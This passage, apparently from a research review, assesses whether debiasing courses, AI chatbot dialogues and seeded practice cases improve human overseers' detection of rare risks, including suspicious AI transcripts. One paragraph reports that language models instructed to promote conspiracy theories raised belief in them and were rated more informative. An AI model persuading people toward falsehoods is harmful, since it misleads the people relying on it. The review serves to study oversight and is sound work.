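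During the same weeks, a teacher in one of the students' regular courses gave them a case that nobody had announced or connected with the game. Each student played the head of a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race that day. Withdrawing meant a certain, significant loss, while racing risked an expensive engine failure. The case is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after launching in unusually cold weather.

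Students could see the danger only by combining two graphs. The first showed the temperatures at which engines had failed. It suggested no clear pattern on its own, and a student who wanted to race could easily stop there. The second, drawn to a different scale, showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Together, the graphs showed that an engine was almost certain to fail in that morning's cold.

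Among the 290 students who did not know the case, 72.2% of those without training chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had already played the training game. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. This estimate is quite imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from these shares, of about 2 to 24 points.

The accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, and the version printed in September 2019 both give a different figure for the reduction, 29%, although they contain the same two percentages. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science website now gives 19%, which matches the two percentages. Korteling and colleagues quote the 19% but misread it as the share of students who showed transfer, and they dismiss the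 effect as marginal partly for that reason. The 19% reduction means that about 13 more out of every 100 students withdrew if they had played the game first.

Students chose their own training sessions rather than being randomly assigned, and 182 did the case after training and 108 before it (the "untrained" group). Keener or more careful students might have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained students did score slightly higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, which could reflect such a difference or an effect of the game. Sellier and colleagues found that training's effect on decisions held when they adjusted for that test, grades and other characteristics. It also held among students who played within a few days of the case, before or after, who should have been much alike. Among those who played within one day of it, 50% of the trained and 86% of the untrained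 chose to race. That comparison rests on only 50 students, but if early volunteers were simply better decision makers, the gap should have shrunk in this group.

The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The share of students who chose to race was 56.8% among those who had played up to 11 days earlier and 63.2% among those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that the effect had not faded. But the later group had only 57 students. Their advantage over untrained students was 9 points, with a confidence interval from about −6 to 24, so the effect could have fully persisted or vanished after seven weeks.

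A larger gap for overseers is that the students judged only one case, and the right answer was to withdraw, so students who had merely become more timid would also have scored as improved. The students' written reasons don't show whether this happened. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. Sellier and colleagues tested the timidity explanation by adjusting for how confident students were in their answers. The effect of training remained barely significant (p = 0.047), but confidence is a poor measure of timidity. A second case, in which racing was safe, would have shown directly whether the game also produced false alarms.

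The case also isn't quite a test of judging rare risks, although it resembles Challenger, because the two graphs together show that failure was close to certain. It requires students to find a serious danger in inconvenient evidence. Overseers need that skill, but it is different from spotting one bad case among thousands or telling a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

Korteling and colleagues object that the students may have learned only to look for disconfirming evidence when testing a hypothesis, while their wider tendency to favor their own beliefs stayed the same. They may well be right, but this matters less for an overseer than for a theory of the mind, because a trick that comes to mind unprompted at the right moment would be enough. Still, almost 59% of the trained students chose to race, which was the wrong answer. An AI-delivered course would need to raise the share of right answers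 on an unannounced case by more than 13 percentage points to do better than a game from the early 2010s.

### Why training stays in the classroom

To use what they have learned, trainees must recognize that a situation calls for a rule, recall the rule, and apply it correctly, all without a prompt. Most tests of debiasing don't measure the first step, because they make it clear that a rule is needed.

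Suppose, as an invented example, that an overseer recognizes half of the situations in which a rule would help, remembers the rule in 80% of those, and then applies it correctly 80% of the time. The rule helps in 32% of the situations where it should. On a questionnaire that is plainly about biases, the overseer doesn't have to recognize the situation, so the same person scores 64%. Better explanations of the rule would raise the last two percentages but not the first, which reduces the result most.

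Experts, too, can fail to recognize when a skill they have applies. Morewedge and colleagues mention weather forecasters, whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains but who are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like patients, change their preference between the same treatments when the figures give deaths instead of survivals. They know enough arithmetic to see that the options are identical, but nothing prompts them to use it.

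Medical teachers have tried teaching doctors rules for when to stop and reconsider, based on situations known to cause errors. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, the results are mixed. In a randomized trial by Jenkins, mental health professionals taught about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. Sherbino found that training in stopping rules did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Both studies used written or computer-based cases, so even the positive result does not show whether the training reduces errors on a ward.

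Training can also focus on recognition itself. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) taught people about ten biases by having them compare situations that look different but can lead to the same error. Korteling and colleagues report that a combined score for four statistical errors had improved four weeks later, but that no single bias had improved reliably.

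A much longer course did better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students who took a semester of critical thinking with 284 in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that students stated the rule themselves and committed to it in front of their classmates. One rule was that money already lost is no reason to carry on. For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder cases, with the rules mixed together so that they couldn't use the date to tell which one applied. When a student got a case wrong, the teacher reminded them of the easy case they had already agreed on.

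By the end of the course, students had improved on four of the five rules, with effects from 0.91 to 2.01. Sixteen months later, they were still ahead of the comparison group on all four when given new questions, though by varying amounts. For the rule that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, the gap between the groups had shrunk from 2.8 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale.

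Unlike Sellier and colleagues, Bishop and colleagues also included two sound arguments, which a good reasoner should accept. Students on the course rated these almost as highly as the other students did, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. After 16 months, though, they rated one of the sound arguments 5.6 out of 7, compared with 6.3 from the other students, which hints that the course made them somewhat too critical.

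This result deserves attention because it is the only one here that covers more than a few months, but only 94 of the 397 students took the last test, and 28 of those had been on the course. Students had also chosen their own classes. The questions always had the same format and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the course. Seeing that format again gave students a strong cue to think as they would in a critical thinking class. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how far the skill transfers to other settings, or which part of the course produced it.

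An overseer of rare risks has a harder time recognizing when to apply the rule than any of these students did. Every sheet of paper the students received had a problem on it. The overseer may review thousands of harmless cases, with no chance to practice the rule, before one calls for it, and that case will probably look much like the others.

### Which of these biases matter for rare risks

Researchers chose the biases in these courses because they matter in intelligence analysis, or because they are common and easy to teach. Some are directly relevant to the overseer's two jobs, detection and estimation, but others have little to do with either.

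| Trained bias | Bearing on rare risks | Does the gain last? |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of base rates (one form of representativeness) | High. Someone who ignores prevalence misjudges how likely a suspicious case is to be bad | Disputed. Large gain at 12 weeks for representativeness as a whole in Morewedge and colleagues, but Swaryandini and colleagues find it hard to overcome |
| Insensitivity to sample size | High. A short record without accidents is weak evidence that accidents are very rare | Only as part of a combined score at 4 weeks, in Aczel and colleagues |
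| Confirmation bias | High. An overseer who expects a case to be safe can explain away a warning | Gains at 8 weeks on questionnaires, and on one unannounced case within about 7 weeks |
| Outcome bias: judging a decision by how it turned out | High. A gamble that came off looks like sound judgment | No lasting gain in Aczel and colleagues |
| Anchoring | Moderate, in estimation. Last year's figure can hold down this year's | Gain at 12 weeks, on an unreliable test |
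| Ignoring regression to the mean | Moderate. Incidents often fall after a bad month whatever anyone did about them | Smaller gain after 16 months in Bishop and colleagues |
| Honoring sunk costs | Moderate. It affects the decision to halt an expensive process, not the spotting of danger | Gain after 16 months in Bishop and colleagues |
| Bias blind spot | Indirect. People who admit to bias may accept checks on their work more readily | Gain at 8 weeks |
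| Attribution error, projection | Low. Both concern judgments about other people | Gains at 8 and 12 weeks |

None of these courses trains people to counter the low-prevalence effect. The effect is not among the 14 biases that Korteling and colleagues list from the experiments they reviewed, and the courses did not measure misses and false alarms over a long run of mostly harmless cases. There is therefore no evidence on whether this kind of training reduces the errors that are best documented in studies of detection.

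Some of the training could make overseers worse at detecting rare risks. An overseer who learns to respect base rates will demand more evidence before flagging a rare kind of case, which could add to the low-prevalence effect. The threshold rule also accounts for the harm of a miss, which can outweigh low prevalence. Overseers taught to consider prevalence but not that harm could reason better about probability and still let more disasters through.

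## AI advice and dialogue: results with the tool and after it

People who have taken a course on biases still have to notice for themselves when one of its rules applies. An AI system that comments on every decision removes that step, so it should be more effective than a course while it is running. But people who never have to notice a problem themselves get no practice at it, so there is less reason to expect a gain once the tool is off.

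### Four biases, with and without a chatbot

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that applies behavioral science to public policy, measured both. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), BIT gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US a series of problems, each designed to provoke a known bias, and randomly assigned them to four groups:

- No AI.
- Optional chat. People could consult "Pip", a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5.
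- Required chat. People had to send Pip at least one message before answering.
- Questions only. People had to send a message, but BIT had told this version of Pip to encourage reflection by asking questions and not to give answers.

In the sunk-cost problem, people imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that the library had a better room for free. Some read that they had already paid a nonrefundable $300, others that they had paid $30. In the outcome-bias problem, they imagined being taxi drivers who had taken the route on which fewer drivers were late (11%, against 15% on the other route). Some read that the passenger caught the flight, others that the passenger missed it. For anchoring, they guessed the number of daily births in the US (about 9,900) after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000. For the decoy effect, they chose between a cheap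 online magazine subscription and a $125 bundle of print and online. Half also saw a decoy, print alone for $125, which makes the bundle look like a bargain.

| Size of the bias | No AI | Optional chat | Required chat | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: extra share keeping the hotel after paying $300 | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: extra share choosing the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
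| Anchoring: rise in the median guess with the high number | 24,000 births | about 10,000 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
| Decoy: drop in the share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Required chat was the only condition that made a statistically clear difference on all four problems. The outcome-bias result is the most relevant to overseers, who may abandon a sound procedure after one unlucky incident.

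On the magazine problem, though, the advice tripled the bias. In BIT's own trials of the chatbot, Pip correctly explained that the decoy was there to push people toward the bundle, but then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice, which may explain the increase. An AI adviser can therefore warn about a bias and still reinforce it in the same answer.

BIT then took the chatbot away and gave everyone two new problems, one about gym memberships with a decoy and one about a cinema ticket that some people had already paid for. The four groups did not differ significantly on either. People whom Pip had talked out of honoring a sunk cost minutes earlier were not detectably better at resisting the next one. With one new problem per bias, this test could easily have missed a small gain. On the original sunk-cost problem, the comparison between groups had a standard error of about 4 points,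 so a true difference of 5 points would usually have gone undetected. Still, any lasting benefit from the chatbot should have been largest this soon after people used it.

Uneven dropout makes all these comparisons less certain. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without AI, 83% in the group with optional chat, 70% with required chat and 65% with questions only. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but BIT compared only the people who finished. They were younger than those who left, less likely to have a job and more likely to have above-median incomes. They may also have been more patient, and patient people may be less biased with or without a chatbot.

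Suppose that everyone who finished with required chat would also have finished without AI. Then, out of every 100 people who started without AI, 70 would have finished either way, and another 24 finished but would have dropped out if required to chat. For dropout alone to explain the fall in the sunk-cost gap from 29 to 16 points, the gap among those 24 would have to be about 67 points. For outcome bias, it would have to be about 96 points, meaning that nearly all of them would let one missed flight decide their route. Gaps that large are possible but unlikely. In BIT's own worst-case calculation, though, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse.

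The people who finished the study also answered problems without AI, so their answers can be used as a further check on whether dropout explains the result. If the required-chat group had shown less bias only because biased people had left, it should also have shown less bias on the cinema ticket problem, which people answered without AI, but it did not. The advice therefore probably did reduce bias, but only while people could consult it.

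### A changed belief can last for months

The best evidence that a conversation with an AI can have lasting effects comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who gave at least 50 then had a three-round conversation with the model, which took about eight minutes. The model argued against some participants' theories and answered the evidence they had given, while with the rest it discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

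Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief fell by about a fifth in both experiments. Costello and colleagues questioned the first group again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. The effect persisted even when the 14% who did not reply were assumed to have gone back to their old beliefs. By comparison, the debiasing games that Morewedge and colleagues tested kept about three quarters of their effect over a similar period.

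The analysis behind these figures contained mistakes. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that a coding error left stray rows in the published data and that the screening rules in the analysis did not match those in the article. *Science* issued the notice while it evaluated corrected results, which Costello and colleagues say match the originals in direction, significance and size. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data archive (September 2026) has slightly smaller samples, of 748 and 1,346 people, but its summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that remained after two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief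 in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to another set of beliefs.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations work by repeating them with 2,193 new people and changing one feature at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in the other, where an unrelated chat lowered it by 1.4. Halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. Warning people that the model would try to change their minds, or presenting the conversation as a debate, also made no detectable difference, although these comparisons could have detected only large ones. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of the standard conversation. But when the model had to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Belief also fell among people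 who distrusted AI, though somewhat less. People gave all these ratings right after the conversation, so the results confirm the size of the effect but don't show how long it lasts.

If dialogue works mainly by supplying facts, it has less to offer an overseer judging a poorly documented risk. A chatbot discussing fraud in the 2020 US election can draw on a large public record. No comparable record exists of how a new AI system or an untried industrial process fails, so a chatbot discussing those risks would probably do little better than the one that had to argue without facts.

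A persuasive conversation can also be wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models told to promote the theory substantially raised belief in it, and people rated them as more informative than the models that argued against it. A later correction reversed the effect, and instructing the model to provide only accurate information greatly weakened it. An organization that wants to change its overseers' beliefs about a risk therefore has to check the argument beforehand, because the overseers may not notice if it is wrong.

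### A month of judging news with a chatbot

When Costello and colleagues contacted people again, they asked about the same sentence the conversation had covered, but an overseer has to judge cases that nobody has discussed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar conversations help people judge such cases.

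The researchers recruited 105 people online and analyzed the 67 who completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. At the start of each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. Half were fake. Participants then discussed these items with a chatbot, which used GPT-4o and Google searches to argue for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items on their own.

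Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the chatbot. Accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot may have undermined people's independent judgment.

The experiment cannot establish that, because no control group did the same sessions without AI. As Rani and colleagues acknowledge, people may have been tired or bored by the end of their third 40-minute session. Accuracy at the start of each session, when people were fresh, fits that explanation. It fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

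The choice of items could also have contributed to the lower accuracy in week 4. All the items came from a pool of 49, and the analysis adjusts for differences between people but not for some items being harder than others. If week 4 had more convincing fakes, accuracy would have fallen without any change in skill. The pool also makes the chatbot look more accurate than it was, because Rani and colleagues started with 55 items and dropped the six that it got wrong. The gain of 21 points therefore shows how much people improve with an adviser that is almost never wrong.

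Nearly all of the 15.3-point fall came from fake items, on which accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, or 26 over the month. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. In an overseer's terms, misses rose sharply and false alarms did not fall to compensate. If people had started by getting 75% of both kinds right, an invented figure, their ability to tell fakes from real news (d') would have fallen from 1.35 to about 0.56, and their reluctance to call anything fake (the criterion) would have risen from 0 to about 0.3.

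The start-of-session results are more useful than the headline results for judging whether training lasts, because they were measured two weeks after the previous conversation, with the tool off and on new items. Even the favorable end of the confidence interval is a gain of less than 2 points. The chatbot did some good if people would have declined further without it, but there is no sign of that. Unlike the professionals who use AI at work, these people did not have much practiced skill to lose.

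People were poor judges of what they had learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who at first doubted that the chatbot was teaching them anything but grew more confident in it. Yet the group as a whole had not become more accurate. A satisfaction survey after an AI-delivered course could be equally misleading.

### Belief about one claim, skill at judging new ones

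The results so far suggest that an AI conversation can change what people believe about one claim for months without making them any better at judging the next claim. A good conversation might lastingly correct an overseer's belief that a backup pump cannot fail. But spotting one bad transcript among thousands of new ones is a skill, and neither BIT nor Rani and colleagues found that such skills improved.

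Some results seem to contradict the pattern. In the first conspiracy experiment, people also rated 15 well-known theories, most of which they had not discussed in their conversation. Average belief in these theories fell by about 3 points after the conversation and was still about 2.5 points below its starting level two months later.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it tested "prebunking", which means refuting a false claim before people encounter it. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot. The content refuted rumors about voter fraud, refuted rumors about outdated voter rolls, or covered a neutral topic. After the election, 4,385 of them answered the same questions again. The table shows how much prebunking changed their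 answers, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Right after | One to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumors it refuted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumors on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |

The prebunking's effect on voters' confidence in the count faded, possibly because the election result changed that confidence far more. Republicans became much more confident after their candidate won. But people still doubted the rumors, including ones the material had never mentioned.

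This looks like transfer and may be useful in itself, but it does not show that people became better judges. All 15 theories and all the election rumors were false, so someone who had only become more skeptical would also reject more of them. The conspiracy experiments provide little evidence about true claims. About 1% of people named a theory that is in fact true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra program. Their belief did not fall, but the confidence interval runs from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52.

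Some conversations appear to produce only skepticism. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what reservations they had, without offering any facts. Belief fell about as much among people who used the chatbot as among those who reflected on their reasons or reservations without AI. When another group reflected on their reservations about ordinary ideas, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, belief in those ideas fell by a similar amount. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change of criterion with no gain in d'.

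A change in general habits of thought would be more valuable, because it could improve judgment of every new claim. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to a 12-minute conversation about humility or an equally long one about something else. In the humility conversation, GPT-4.1 asked a question at every turn, and had people explain the idea in their own words, then apply it to given situations, then invent examples. Humility rose by 0.19 points more on a seven-point scale than in the control group (g = 0.46), and the difference was the same two weeks later.

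This is excellent retention, but the only outcome is a six-item self-report questionnaire with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". After 12 minutes of learning why humility is good, people may agree with such statements more readily without thinking any differently. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they did not measure behavior, and argue that no good behavioral test of general humility exists yet. Even if the change is real, its value to an overseer depends on which belief they start to doubt. Overseers will catch more problems if they doubt that "this case is fine like all the others", but fewer if they doubt their own suspicions.

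This table compares the studies on the four tests of a lasting gain. All the results were measured with the tool off. A "false alarm" here means rejecting something true or genuine.

| Study | New claims or cases | Longest delay | Could it detect false alarms? | Result without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIT | Two new problems | Minutes | No | No difference between groups |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Other theories, all false | 2 months | Barely | Belief stayed lower |
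| Rani and colleagues | New items, half of them real | 2 weeks | Yes | No gain |
| Linegar and colleagues | Other rumors, all false | 1 to 3 weeks | No | Belief in rumors stayed lower |
| Meyer and colleagues | None | Minutes | Yes, for ordinary beliefs | Both kinds of belief weakened |
| Mahjabin and Baten | None | 2 weeks | No | Self-rated humility stayed higher |

Only Rani and colleagues' experiment covered all four tests, and it found no lasting gain. It was a single small study without a control group, so the evidence that AI dialogue does not build skill is much weaker than the evidence that it changes beliefs. None of the studies used professional overseers or made the bad cases rare.

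Still, a lasting change of belief could be more useful to an overseer than it first appears, because some beliefs affect every case. Suppose an overseer thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a conversation about past disasters convinces them that it is 10,000 times as bad. If they act on that belief, they will require less evidence before raising an alarm in every later case, so the dialogue will have corrected their criterion without raising their d'. None of these experiments tested for this effect, and people who accept a figure in conversation may not use it on their next shift.

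### Giving answers or asking questions

BIT's experiment compared a chatbot that gives answers with one that asks questions, which many designers of AI tutors hope will teach more. While the chatbot was available, giving answers worked better. The questions-only group was not significantly less biased than the no-AI group on any of the four problems in the table, although it did answer two versions of a moral dilemma more consistently. Once the chatbot was gone, neither group had an advantage. Slightly fewer people finished in the questions-only group (65%) than in the group given answers (70%), but most of the dropout in both groups came from having to chat at all.

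Rani and colleagues report a more hopeful result for guiding questions. They used an AI model to classify what their chatbot did in each conversation, and compared this with how well people spotted fakes. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did slightly worse while it was helping (r = −0.18, which could be chance), but better on their own afterward (r = 0.29) and at the start of sessions (r = 0.46). Start-of-session accuracy tended to be lower when the chatbot gave away the answer at the outset (r = −0.31).

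These correlations are weak evidence that a chatbot can make practice harder and learning better. Rani and colleagues examined 21 kinds of conversational move, so a few were likely to stand out by chance. They also did not assign people to different styles of conversation. The chatbot adapted its replies to each person, and may have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. The start-of-session figures include the first session, when people judged the items before they had talked to the chatbot. Questions about people's confidence went with worse results when they later worked on their own (r = −0.42).

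The chatbot that Meyer and colleagues built asked questions but supplied no facts, and the results suggest that this kind of reflection weakens sound beliefs as well as unsound ones. Answers supply the facts, which *Just the Facts* identified as the main factor in changing a belief, but a person can accept them without working anything out. The older debiasing games avoided both problems by making players decide first and then showing them their mistakes.

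An AI dialogue could follow the same order. The overseer would commit to a verdict and give reasons, and the chatbot would ask what evidence might change that verdict before revealing the answer and the facts behind it. None of these experiments tested such a design. It requires cases with known answers and takes longer than ordinary advice. Overseers at work usually cannot quit when a chatbot slows them down, as BIT's volunteers could, but they can type whatever gets them to the answer fastest.

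## Practice cases, feedback and recalibration for spotting rare cases

Most training in spotting rare cases needs cases with known answers, because real work contains few bad cases and seldom shows which ones overseers missed. This includes training with a chatbot that makes overseers commit to a verdict before it reveals the answer. An organization can supply these cases by seeding, which means placing known bad cases among the real ones and telling overseers after each verdict on a seeded case whether they were right. Besides providing feedback, seeding makes overseers see bad cases more often, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect.

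Recalibration, which corrects the probabilities that overseers state, needs seeded cases too, to find out how far off those probabilities are.

### How many cases to seed

If 10 of every 10,000 real cases are bad, adding 1,100 seeded bad cases raises the share of bad cases the overseer sees to 10% and increases the workload by 11%. Reaching 50% takes 9,980 seeded cases and doubles the workload. These numbers barely change if real bad cases are even rarer, because seeded cases already make up nearly all of the bad cases.

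In the hospital study of mammograms, the researchers seeded far fewer cases, enough to measure misses but not to prevent them.

Software already places seeded cases, records the verdicts and gives feedback at airports and on platforms where people label images. An AI system could also write realistic cases, choose the kinds that a particular overseer tends to miss, and present them when that person's attention drops. The experiments below used ready-made images in random or fixed sequences, so they tested none of these uses of AI. If an AI writes the cases, overseers could learn to recognize its style instead of the danger.

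### Short blocks with many bad cases

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published an early test of the idea in 2007, which Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 images in which half the images contained a target and people did get feedback. With these blocks, people missed no larger a share of the targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%.

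They also raised more false alarms, and their d' stayed about the same, so they had become more willing to flag images but no better at telling them apart. Still, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses, and only the blocks increased detection. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people use the blocks with feedback to estimate how common targets are, then carry that estimate into the rest of the work.

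Two later studies used such blocks with cytologists, who screen cell samples for cervical cancer, and with newly trained airport screeners. Both groups became more willing to flag cases, and their ability to tell cases apart (d') also rose. Chen and Howe think the materials explain the difference. Frequent targets can restore some of this ability when rarity has reduced it.

How long the effect lasts is disputed. Chen and Howe say it wears off within a few dozen cases. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a much longer-lasting effect. In that study, users of a medical labeling app judged blocks of 80 images of skin lesions, each either a melanoma or a harmless mole. After a block with feedback in which half the images were melanomas, they were more willing to answer "melanoma" in their next block. The shift was as large in the second half of that block as in the first. It also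 showed no sign of fading over gaps between blocks that ranged from minutes to days. The same pattern appeared among the 40% of block pairs that were more than two hours apart.

The effect faded faster in search tasks, where people look for a target among many objects, whereas here they judged a single lesion. That difference may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this directly.

The skin-lesion result comes closer than most to showing a lasting effect of training, since it appeared on new images, after a delay and without further feedback. But the effects were small to medium (Cohen's d between 0.2 and 0.5), and only 16% of the pairs were a day or more apart. The lasting change was a greater readiness to flag cases, while d', which measures the ability to tell cases apart, barely changed.

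The opposite shift also lasted. After a block with 20% melanomas and feedback, people were more reluctant to answer "melanoma" in the next block. Practice at a realistic prevalence could therefore teach overseers to miss more rare cases if it comes with feedback on every case. Blocks without feedback had no clear lasting effect in either direction.

### Scattering seeded cases through the work

A block of practice takes overseers away from their work, so Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether single practice cases scattered through the work would be as effective. In four experiments, students searched for a letter among similar letters.

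In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes. Each student did one block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with 50 extra displays. Some students saw the extra displays in a single session halfway through, and half of those displays contained a T. For the others, the extra displays were scattered at random and all contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Students got feedback only on the extra displays, where a red circle marked the T after they answered.

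Both methods increased hits on the ordinary displays, with no reliable difference between them. Students also took longer before answering that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. False alarms did not rise, but they were too rare to be informative. Students made them on at most about 2% of displays in every condition, because a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it. With so few false alarms, Becker and colleagues could not calculate d' or the criterion in the usual way, but they argue that d' probably improved.

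The second experiment tested whether the gain extends to kinds of target that are not seeded. The researchers had 160 students look for either a T or an O, and varied how often each letter appeared in the 50 seeded displays. The table shows how much hits on a letter improved (Cohen's d), by the letter's share of the seeded displays.

| Share of seeded displays with that letter | Improvement in hits on it |
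|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw only Ts in the seeded displays got better at finding Ts but not Os. If seeding simply made people more thorough, they should have improved at finding both letters.

To find out why, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students in a third experiment, with one target letter in 80% of the seeded displays and the other in 20%. Seeding raised hits from 68.0% to 75.6%. Most of the gain came from a drop in misses where students never looked at the target, from 17.8% to 12.5% of the displays with a target. Misses where they looked at the target but failed to recognize it did not change reliably. Students looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most in the seeded displays, such as Qs if that target was the O, but they did not inspect more letters before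 giving up.

In the last experiment, about half of the 81 students received no feedback, so they had no sign of which displays were seeded. Across both groups, the hit rate for the frequently seeded letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the gain did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeding works mainly by making a kind of target seem more common.

Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people who miss a seeded target without learning of it cannot adjust to its presence. Feedback may also help people detect the less frequently seeded letter. Detection of that letter improved slightly in the group with feedback (d = 0.27) and hardly changed in the other (d = 0.02). The group with feedback found more targets overall, 75% against 68%, which Becker and colleagues attribute partly to motivation. But those averages include the control block, where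 neither group got feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

All these gains were measured in blocks with seeding. Because block order was random, some students did the block without seeding second, but Becker and colleagues do not report whether those students kept any of the improvement. Until someone tests this, scattered seeding is best treated as an aid that has to be kept in place.

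### When bad cases resemble safe ones

Chen and Howe had hoped to improve breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They proposed having only one person read each image and using the time saved for seeded images with feedback, so that the total workload would stay the same.

The researchers tested this with simple computer-drawn images, first of letters and then of blurred disks that stood in for tumors. Real targets appeared in 4% of images. Raising the share of targets people saw to 44% required about 71 seeded images for every 100 others. The researchers told people about the seeding because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

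With letters, hits probably rose and so did false alarms, and there was weak evidence that d', a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, increased. With the disks, which were easy to confuse with the noisy background, hits probably rose too, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d' did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

The experiments were small, with 14 first readers in each, and they compared seeding with adding a second reader, which is a harder test than comparing it with one person's ordinary work. A d' about equal to that of double reading is therefore a decent result for a single reader. But the false alarms matter more for overseers. False alarms stayed rare in Becker's experiments, where target and non-target were easy to tell apart on inspection, and rose sharply when the two looked alike. Judging a suspicious AI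 transcript is more like judging a blurred disk than identifying a T, so anyone who seeds such material should expect more false alarms and decide beforehand how many they would accept to prevent one miss.

### Fictional threats at airports

Many airports already use Threat Image Projection (TIP) in baggage screening. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the software inserts prerecorded images of threats, such as bombs, guns and knives, into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise lack, since real threats almost never turn up.

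When a screener spots a fictional threat, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. It also records screeners' performance. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. According to Becker and colleagues, authorities have so far used TIP mainly to train and monitor staff, rather than to raise detection directly by changing what screeners expect to see.

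Some evidence suggests that TIP raises detection anyway. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that threat detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that did not. Screeners also said TIP made the job more engaging. This evidence comes closest to real oversight of a rare danger, but it is limited. Becker and colleagues mention no false-alarm rates, and the airports that adopted TIP may have differed from the others in staffing or management. TIP performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check whether the gain lasts or whether detection falls again when a checkpoint switches TIP off.

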